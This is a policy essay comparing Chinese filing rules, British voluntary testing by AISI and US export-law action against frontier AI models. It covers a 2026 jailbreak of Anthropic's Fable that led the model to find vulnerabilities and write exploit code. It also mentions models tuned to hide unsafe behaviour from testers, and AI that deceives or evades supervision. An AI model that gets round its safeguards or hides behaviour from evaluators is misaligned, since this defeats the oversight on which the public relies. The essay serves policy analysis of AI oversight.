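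Goodwill matters much less in such a system than under voluntary testing, because even a company that resents the review has to go through it. Officials also do not need proof of danger before they act, which suits a technology whose developers cannot reliably predict what it will do.

However, the filing system gives the government leverage only when a company wants to offer a service to the public. Unlike the US rules, Article 17 does not require companies to report planned training runs.

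### Opacity, growth and censorship

Critics reasonably call the procedure opaque. No official document explains what the CAC asks in its own tests, and Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on basic points such as who carries them out. A company's experience could be out of date within three months. The Hangzhou firm's employee said that passing took "a bit of guessing and adjusting".

In one sense this uncertainty adds to the CAC's power. A company that does not know exactly what is allowed will tend to be more cautious than it needs to be, and officials can raise new concerns without amending a regulation. An editorial comment accompanying DigiChina's *Translation* of the 2018 assessment rules makes this point more generously. It suggests that by focusing on outcomes and leaving the methods to companies, the CAC could compare different solutions across the industry and revise its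 own approach. Sheehan likewise thinks the registry has become a flexible tool for several purposes.

But a company given vague instructions has to guess why it failed, and may block a harmless subject while leaving the real problem alone. Since so little of the procedure is in the law, the CAC could also relax it as quietly as it introduced it. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was considering full review only for riskier models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and lower companies' costs.

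Zhang raises a different objection, that the Chinese government cares too much about the growth of its AI companies to be strict with them. The state makes policy for the industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys from it. In 2023 it was also trying to revive a weak economy and respond to American restrictions on advanced chips. The ministries responsible for science and industry act as a counterweight to the CAC. Writing in early 2024, Zhang knew of no case of officials using the new AI laws to hold a Chinese company responsible for infringing someone's rights. Zhang also noted that the first approvals came just two weeks after the Measures took effect.

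Everyone involved knows that Beijing wants Alibaba and ByteDance to compete with American developers, which seriously weakens any claim that the CAC could keep a leading company out of the market for long. It matters less for the CAC's ability to obtain changes. A regulator can want a product to succeed and still insist on corrections first, and repeated rounds of testing suit that purpose well because they normally aim for an acceptable model rather than a ban. But if a company could fix a fault only by making the model much less capable or delaying it for a year, officials who want growth would face a difficult choice about whether to insist on the fix.

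Chinese regulators have so far cared most about politics, which raises the objection that their tests enforce censorship. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three leading Chinese chatbots gave no information when asked about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. The *Financial Times* found that most Chinese chatbots also rejected questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. This censorship harms users and is a strong reason for another country not to copy the Chinese tests.

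The same refusals are evidence that the filing system gave the government leverage. Several competing companies with different models withheld the same facts, even though they had strong commercial reasons to give helpful answers. The filing system does not fully explain this, because Chinese companies were censoring online content long before 2023 and would have known what to avoid. But the review let officials check that the models complied and send them back if they did not.

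The CAC could in principle use the same procedure to ask about other dangers. The 2024 technical document already tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people, replicate itself, write malicious software or help to create biological or chemical weapons. These are close to the dangers in the American order. But TC260 attached no question bank, sample or pass mark to these long-term risks. None of the 31 risks mentions weapons or hacking by name, although a tester could perhaps place some dangerous answers under national security or prohibited content. The 2025 standard omits the chapter of general provisions that contained the warning about long-term risks.

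Zhang complained in 2024 that the security assessments focused on controlling information and neglected other aspects of AI safety, and that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Bit Wise's sources all expected content security to be "front and center" in the CAC's own tests. A model could therefore spend months in review, have its answers about Chinese history changed, and be released to the public without any official checking whether it could help someone make a weapon.

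## The case for voluntary testing: the UK after Bletchley

British officials wanted to test for dangers that the Chinese filing left out, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, but they had no legal power to make a company hand over a model. They had to rely on promises made in 2023 and on testers the companies might want to work with.

### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit session of 2 November, lists the governments and companies that took part. The governments were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, and the European Union also took part. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

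Participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment both before and after release. Developers would remain responsible for testing their own models, while governments would ensure that someone outside the company also tested them. The wording is not binding. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating, governments would "plan to" share results, and everyone had a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. No company committed to providing a particular model by a particular date, and the statement specifies no consequence for refusing.

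The Bletchley text also gave Britain less than the summit suggested. Governments accepted a growing role in the outside testing of models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American, Mistral was French, and Google DeepMind was based in London but had an American parent. Read literally, the text left most of the testing to the US government and offered other countries a share of the results where sharing was safe and appropriate.

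China took no part in this statement. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, along with 27 other countries and the European Union, but the Declaration covered the risks of AI, the responsibilities of developers and the need for cooperation. Sunak (2023) credited the testing plan to "like-minded governments" and AI companies when he announced it in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*.

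Sunak called the plan a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' decision to "deepen" the access they already gave Britain. That access dated from May 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June the government announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies, but not the technical details.

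The summit did not settle the details either. TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) noted that Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed from the promise in June, or what kind of access governments would get. Accounts also differ on which companies agreed to what. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Hogarth, the institute's chair, counted nine companies that had agreed to testing before and after release, perhaps treating Google and Google DeepMind as one. *Safety first?* (2024), an article by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, named only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to pre-release access.

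If the companies made more detailed commitments, neither they nor the government published them. A company could give AISI a model one day before launch and say it had provided "early" access, or launch without any British test and say it had never promised one for that model. Critics could reasonably accuse it of breaking the spirit of Bletchley, but they could not point to a published term it had broken.

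### From one researcher to an institute

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, only one of the responsible department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher had three years' experience in the field, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Ministers gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. Hogarth tracked its progress by its researchers' combined years of frontier AI experience, a crude but informative measure. The total passed 50 within 11 weeks. By January 2024, after the taskforce had become AISI, Hogarth reported 168 years across 23 technical researchers, an average of about seven years each.

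Several of AISI's staff came from the companies whose models they would test. Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. AISI also hired outside specialists, such as the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, and its advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The AI Security Institute, as AISI is now called, puts its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI still cannot match the companies' salaries. Apart from senior leaders, its staff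 earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

AISI tests models in the four areas that ministers had planned. Its misuse work concentrates on chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and its loss-of-control work examines models that can act on their own. In an early experiment on social effects, researchers invented profiles of teenagers with the same interests but richer or poorer parents, and checked whether a model recommended different careers.

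### How AISI tests a model

In the first negotiations over access, British officials asked for the model weights, which would have let them study a model's inner workings. The companies considered this out of the question, TIME reported, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments, democratic or not, might demand the same. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface and dropped the request.

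That left the tests running on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch. Some researchers feared that a company could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour from those tests. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Irving explained that a tester can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives expert help with the first could do so with the second.

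The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot test every model, so it chooses those likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using training compute as one clue. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that researchers write down their methods, scoring rules and even a draft of the report before they receive the model, so that they can begin at once and have less room to reinterpret the results. They use code names for the company and the exercise, and share the details only with staff who need to know.

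Ideally, the developer provides both the version of the model it intends to release and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. With only the release version, testers may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has been trained not to show it. AISI also wants to train the model further on particular tasks, see the company's own test results and talk to the engineers who know the model best.

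In the quickest tests, the model answers large sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers using experts' marking schemes. In another automated test, the model has to find data hidden in a target computer system, which may take many steps. If the results are worrying, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The most laborious method resembles a clinical trial. Some novices attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and researchers measure whether those with the model do better.

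AISI has sorted these methods into three tiers, which it described as an ideal it was still working towards. The light tier takes one to two weeks including the report, the standard tier another week or two, and the most intensive tier several weeks. If a company provides a model three weeks before launch, AISI could probably complete the first two tiers, but a worrying result in the second would leave no time for the third. The company therefore influences how thorough the testing is by choosing when to hand over the model. AISI has considered testing a similar, earlier version instead, but does not yet know how to establish that two versions are similar enough.

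Testers then report privately to the developer. The AI Safety Institute (2024) told companies that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. AISI publishes only a selection of its results. It keeps its methods confidential because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the tests.

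### Understanding before legislation

The British government presented this arrangement as an alternative to early regulation. A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) asked in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not yet properly understand. The government would first learn to evaluate models itself. Hogarth made a similar case for recruiting experts. He quoted the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's claim that nobody in government could get the technology right, and answered that this could not remain true if society was to manage the technology's progress. A year later AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that testing gave governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

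Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak's premise was too bleak. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he pointed to a large body of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. That is a fair reply on discrimination or privacy, but it is less convincing on whether next year's model could help someone make a weapon, which even its developers could not predict.

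A stronger reply to Sunak's argument seems to be that legislators need to understand very little about models to require companies to let a government laboratory test them, even though they need to understand a great deal to specify which models are safe. His argument therefore supports delaying safety standards much better than it supports letting companies decide whether to grant access. The American order had already shown that a government could impose a duty on companies in order to learn about their models.

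### What trust can obtain

AISI's supporters also believe companies will show capable testers more than they would write on an official form. Companies have a reason to do so, because state testers can draw on national security knowledge that developers lack. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

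OpenAI's cooperation is good evidence for this view. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the company gave AISI helpful-only versions when the institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger, and it fixed weaknesses they found. The US Commerce Department could have asked OpenAI to describe such a monitor in a questionnaire, but a written answer would not have let officials attack the monitor itself.

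A law could order a company to provide the same versions of a model, but it would have more difficulty making engineers volunteer which prompts bring out the model's best performance or mention a weakness nobody had asked about. A resentful company could comply fully and still be of little help, so trust probably matters more for the quality of cooperation than for access itself.

Voluntary testing has not given AISI full access, either. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train leading models, although the institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to developers' approaches. Perhaps companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. Under the American reporting duty, companies would at least have had to tell officials that a training run was under way and how they were protecting it.

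Depending on goodwill also gives AISI a reason to be gentle with companies whose next models it hopes to test. Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that incentive has ever softened a finding, because they see only the results that AISI chooses to publish.

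### A country with few developers

British ministers also have an argument for voluntary testing based on where the companies are. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he said frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, and warned that legislating alone could restrict Britain's access to foreign technology. The CAC can make Chinese companies wait because they need Chinese customers, but an American developer could probably do without British customers for a while.

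*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, starts from the fact that these companies have released some models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. But Britain had no law on frontier testing, so such a law cannot explain the British delays. The delays show that a company can go without releasing a model in Britain for a time, but not that compulsory testing would lead it to do so.

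The Ada Lovelace Institute did not think Britain's position was so weak. It proposed making access a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people, preferably in line with American and European rules. A company might well leave Britain rather than hand over its model weights, but it seems unlikely to give up British customers to avoid a two-week test that it already allows voluntarily. The ministers' warning is therefore a stronger argument against a heavy licensing system than against a narrow duty to provide access.

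### Testing without powers

Six months after Bletchley, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI's approach did not give proper assurance that AI was safe. Its researchers had interviewed dozens of specialists in AI testing and in the safety procedures of other industries. They cited reports that three of the four major developers had not provided the pre-release access AISI wanted. Even with access, testers could usually only prompt a model, not inspect its training data.

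The researchers also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version and the public receives another. Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour or override its safeguards. AISI can reduce this risk by retesting after release, but by then people are already using the product.

They objected mainly that AISI could not block a release or attach conditions to one. They compared the arrangement to a drug industry in which manufacturers set the standards and regulators cannot refuse approval. They concluded that testing is meaningful only if a regulator has legal power to keep a product off the market, and wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators that power, along with a right to models, training data and documentation.

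AISI replies that it never offered assurance of that kind. It described its work as a "supplementary layer of oversight" and refused to call any model safe. Irving said that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and the critics' findings support his view. If current tests cannot establish whether a model is safe, a regulator who had to approve each release would often have to decide on inadequate evidence, and might delay harmless models or give dangerous ones the state's endorsement.

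The history of drug regulation weakens that answer, however, because the FDA could block unsafe drugs for 24 years before Congress required clinical trials. A regulator can have the power to refuse approval before good tests exist, and that power gives companies a reason to help improve the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argued that approval powers would encourage testing methods that serve the public. A test that cannot prove a model safe may still show that it is dangerous, but AISI has no power to act on such a result.

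AISI's leaders did not defend voluntary access as a permanent arrangement. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the new Labour government's plan to give the institute a legal basis, calling this critical to its "power and independence". Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) described the institute as highly effective but still reliant on the companies' goodwill. That same month, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over access among the gaps in British policy. In September, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

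### The American agreements of August 2024

The United States adopted the British method while its own reporting duty was still in force. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, each provided for access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

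Voluntary testing filled the largest gap in the executive order, which entitled the Commerce Department to a company's test results but not to the model. Compulsory reporting and voluntary testing could also have helped each other. Compulsory notice of a training run would have let American testers know months ahead which model to ask for, and officials could have used the test results to decide what to ask in the next questionnaire.

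The American institute planned to work closely with AISI in advising the two companies on safety improvements. The institutes had signed their own agreement in April 2024, and they later tested models together. This gave British testers a partner in the country where most of the developers were based.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed these agreements even though the US government had already claimed the power to make developers report. British ministers could object that the companies were based in the United States and could not leave it as easily as they could withhold a model from Britain. Still, the agreements show that a government can require information by law and also persuade developers to provide a model voluntarily.

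## The case that leverage came from general state powers, not from any of the three designs

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law, rather than any law written for AI, to make a company shut down a frontier model that was already on sale. President Trump had revoked the 2023 reporting duty, and the voluntary testing agreements gave officials no authority over releases.

The episode is the best evidence for the sceptical view that developers respond to the state's wider power over them, and that it matters little whether they also answer a questionnaire, file a chatbot with regulators or give government testers access to a model. A government can restrict a company's exports, cancel its contracts, keep it out of a market or telephone its chief executive. Even the US reporting duty of 2023 depended on an older general power, the Defense Production Act.

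### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report.

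Officials seem to have asked Anthropic to act before they ordered it to. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked the company to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that it refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic did not mention any such request in its public statements of 12 and 30 June.

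The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours.

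### The legal grounds

The government did not publish the letter, but an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), gives the letter's two stated grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS, the bureau behind the AI surveys of 2024, tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export because a foreign military-intelligence service might obtain the item.

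Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law also has a "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California as an export to that engineer's home country. An export order could therefore apply to Anthropic's own staff.

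The department had to stretch its powers to cover Fable. It treated a model as controlled technology for the first time, and it treated using the model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite position on remote use of software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called that breadth unprecedented.

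Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. But Anthropic obeyed before any judge had considered the directive, which helps the sceptics' case. A government can get a great deal from a legally doubtful power if the company cannot risk defying it while the courts decide.

### A disputed danger

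Neither side denied that someone had got past one of Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and fix any flaws, and had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

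Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reported that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. This account is more specific than anything the government has published, but it comes from the party with the most at stake. Mayer Brown criticized the legal reasoning but thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

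Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but left Fable blocked. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again on 1 July.

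In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for their research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

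In 18 days, the government had stopped a model, got its safeguards changed and secured better access to future models. No US or British official had achieved anything comparable as quickly using the 2023 designs.

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". Sceptics suspect that OpenAI was influenced by Anthropic's treatment, and fear of an export order may well explain why it accepted a launch plan it disliked. But that fear cannot explain why the company began working with the administration on the release, which a source told Axios happened before Anthropic withdrew its models.

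### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which promised a voluntary system. The order gave security agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

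Officials also had to design a framework through which a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Because the partners receive the model first, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

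Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article in Just Security, written before the directive to Anthropic, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute. But the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section of the order and does not affect their powers under export law.

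The administration finished the framework at the beginning of August and presented it at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Those present agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), but the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Smaller AI companies objected that they could not read it. The framework was also limited in scope, as it was to exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

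By early September OpenAI had put its forthcoming Astra model through the review. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking ability, and Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

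### Is it licensing in practice?

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that several steps together created this system. The government now sets the standard a model has to meet, influences who gets the model first, and tells companies when a wide release is acceptable. On 8 July, for instance, Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light". Conner sees the export order as an implicit threat behind every later request, so a developer that volunteers for review knows what might happen if it refuses.

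Trump's opponents on the left share this complaint with a think tank friendlier to the technology industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as establishing involuntary licensing under a voluntary name, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The licensing label fits Fable better than GPT-5.6. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed a government licence before it could let foreigners use its models, which is licensing in the ordinary legal sense. No comparable order prohibited OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone. If OpenAI had gone ahead, the government would have had to send another letter and defend another doubtful reading of export law, perhaps in court. Such a threat is powerful, but a company willing to fight could test it in a way it could not test a clear licensing statute.

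The framework is also some evidence against the sceptics' view. If general powers were enough, the administration would have had little reason to build a test for hacking ability and a regular procedure for early access. Officials had just used export law against one model, yet they evidently still wanted to examine the next one before its release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need this hacking test, because it can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

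### The Chinese state's wider hold

Chinese officials were also giving orders to technology companies long before companies had to file their chatbots. In April 2018 Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, disappeared temporarily from Chinese app stores for circulating content that officials considered inappropriate. The authorities made the company combine its algorithms with human review to bring the content into line with socialist values. By February 2023, two months before the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI, they had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms.

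Zhang, who records these cases, also describes the wider campaign against Chinese technology firms from 2020 to 2022. Officials opened major cases and imposed penalties faster than American and European regulators could, given those regulators' long legislative processes and judicial oversight. A company that had lived through this would have been reluctant to dispute whether its chatbot had "public opinion properties". The campaign probably helps explain how the CAC could turn a simple registry into an approval requirement before the law changed.

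How much of the compliance comes from the state's general powers is difficult to measure, because no Chinese developer has faced the filing system without them. The state can also use those powers to enforce its AI rules. In the summer of 2023, shortly before the new Measures took effect, Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. The timing suggests that officials were using their power over the store to enforce the Measures.

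Still, fear of the state explains a company's willingness to comply more than its success in complying. The Hangzhou firm that failed the CAC's tests the first time was already trying to pass. Without the filing system, officials might have found unacceptable answers only after users had seen them, much as they did with Toutiao's content. The state's general powers probably account for most of the companies' obedience, and the filing system for much of the state's detailed control over the models' answers.

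### Blunt and selective power

An official with a general power has to fit the problem to what the law allows. The Commerce Department was worried about one jailbreak, but export law let it control who could receive the model. As a result, Americans lost access to a product because of an order about foreigners. Rozenshtein noted that such controls might also lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. In China, according to Zhang, the campaign of 2020 to 2022 unintentionally frightened investors away from consumer technology.

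The Fable case only partly supports the argument, made by defenders of a designed system, that regular reports and tests would let a government act earlier and more precisely. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. The letter therefore came from a government that had already examined the model. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall.

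Anthropic has since started drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily someone could discover it. The first criterion would have required officials to compare Fable with models already on sale. They might still have disagreed with Anthropic about the answer, but both sides could have tested it.

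Government testers also helped to end the dispute. CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Export law had forced Anthropic to negotiate, but officials needed people who knew how to test a model to find out whether the repair worked. The United States had such people because the institute had spent two years doing voluntary testing.

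Favouritism is harder to rule out. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on rival models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Fable. None of this proves that the order was a punishment. Amazon's report concerned Anthropic's model, and the government soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model too. But because officials published neither the letter nor a standard, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was motivated by security or by a grudge.

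The framework has not solved this problem. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that no public criteria determine who can be a trusted partner. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from left and right wanted the document published, and that the document's preview had largely left out open-source developers. Conner raises the hypothetical case of an administration giving one party's campaign early access to a new model and denying it to the other's, which the secrecy would make hard to detect.

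Some people on each side of the Fable dispute, and some on neither, want Congress to pass a statute so that the government no longer has to improvise. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein wants meaningful standards and a defined procedure. Conner would allow the president to restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. All three accept the sceptics' point that a state needs the power to stop a model, but they want a law written for that purpose so that the state does not have to rely on general powers.

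The sceptical view also groups together powers that did not work equally well. Anthropic resisted the Defense Department for months, even though, as Bove notes, the company relied heavily on federal contracts. It then reportedly refused an informal request to withdraw Fable, but gave way when it received a binding order under export law. Procurement and private pressure therefore failed with Anthropic, although they may have worked with OpenAI.

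Britain fits the theory least well. It had no export controls over American models and no comparable contracts to cancel, yet its testers got early access to several leading models and persuaded companies to fix weaknesses. Sceptics can point to the White House's request to keep models from British testers, and to Anthropic's decision in September 2026 not to submit its latest model.

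## What each government learned about the models

By late summer 2024, the US Commerce Department had received answers that American developers were required to give, and AISI had published its first test results. Bit Wise reported that the CAC had accepted filings for 190 models. The three governments had learned different things, and some of that information is more trustworthy than the rest.

On hacking, for example, a developer can report that its own staff found a new model able to exploit unknown software flaws. An official can ask a chatbot to write malicious code and learn whether it refuses. If the developer agrees to switch off the safeguards, a government laboratory can put the model on a simulated company network and see how far it gets.

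People disagree about whether compulsory disclosure or official testing is more useful. A developer should be able to give the fullest account of its model because it has months to study it, all the training records and the engineers who built it, but it also designs its own tests. Officials can choose what to test, but they usually have only days or weeks to do it.

### The answers BIS collected

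Public evidence shows that American companies answered the government's questions, but not what they said. In a September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS wrote that it had collected information through its mandatory January survey. It did not name the companies, give the number of replies or describe any results.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and computing clusters. That is a remarkably wide range for an agency that had surveyed the leading developers less than eight months earlier. BIS may have kept it wide to protect the respondents, since a precise figure for such a small industry might help outsiders guess who they were.

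BIS also observed in the notice that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Unless BIS also asked about smaller models, companies would therefore have had few test results to report. Their answers probably dealt mainly with planned training and security. Officials could not have learned much about either by testing a finished model, so the survey may have been quite valuable even if it contained little about dangerous abilities.

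BIS based its claim that such information was "vital" on the pilot survey, according to FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology. But BIS gave no example of something it had learned, and it was then asking to make the survey permanent. Confidentiality partly excuses the lack of examples, but it also means that outsiders have to take the agency's word for the survey's value.

BIS never finished the rule that would have required quarterly updates from developers, and its notice mentions no survey after the one in January 2024. If there was no later survey, the information the government had required from developers was a year old when President Trump revoked the order, and they had released several important models since.

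### What the CAC can see

The Chinese government has probably learned more than any other about how chatbots answer political questions in Chinese. Its officials see each company's filing documents and can try the company's model themselves. With 190 accepted filings, the CAC could compare how different developers handled the same subject and see which questions their models most often got wrong.

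The CAC learns much less about what a model could do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it. Its test accounts let officials try the product that the public will use, with the safeguards working. The CAC wants the chatbot to refuse forbidden questions, but those refusals make it harder to measure dangerous abilities. If the model is open-weight, a user can retrain it until it stops refusing.

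A bank of questions is also a poor way to measure hacking or loss of control. An official can judge from a single reply whether a chatbot has insulted a national hero. But someone has to give a model tools and let it work for hours to find out whether it can break into a network or pursue a goal while avoiding supervision.

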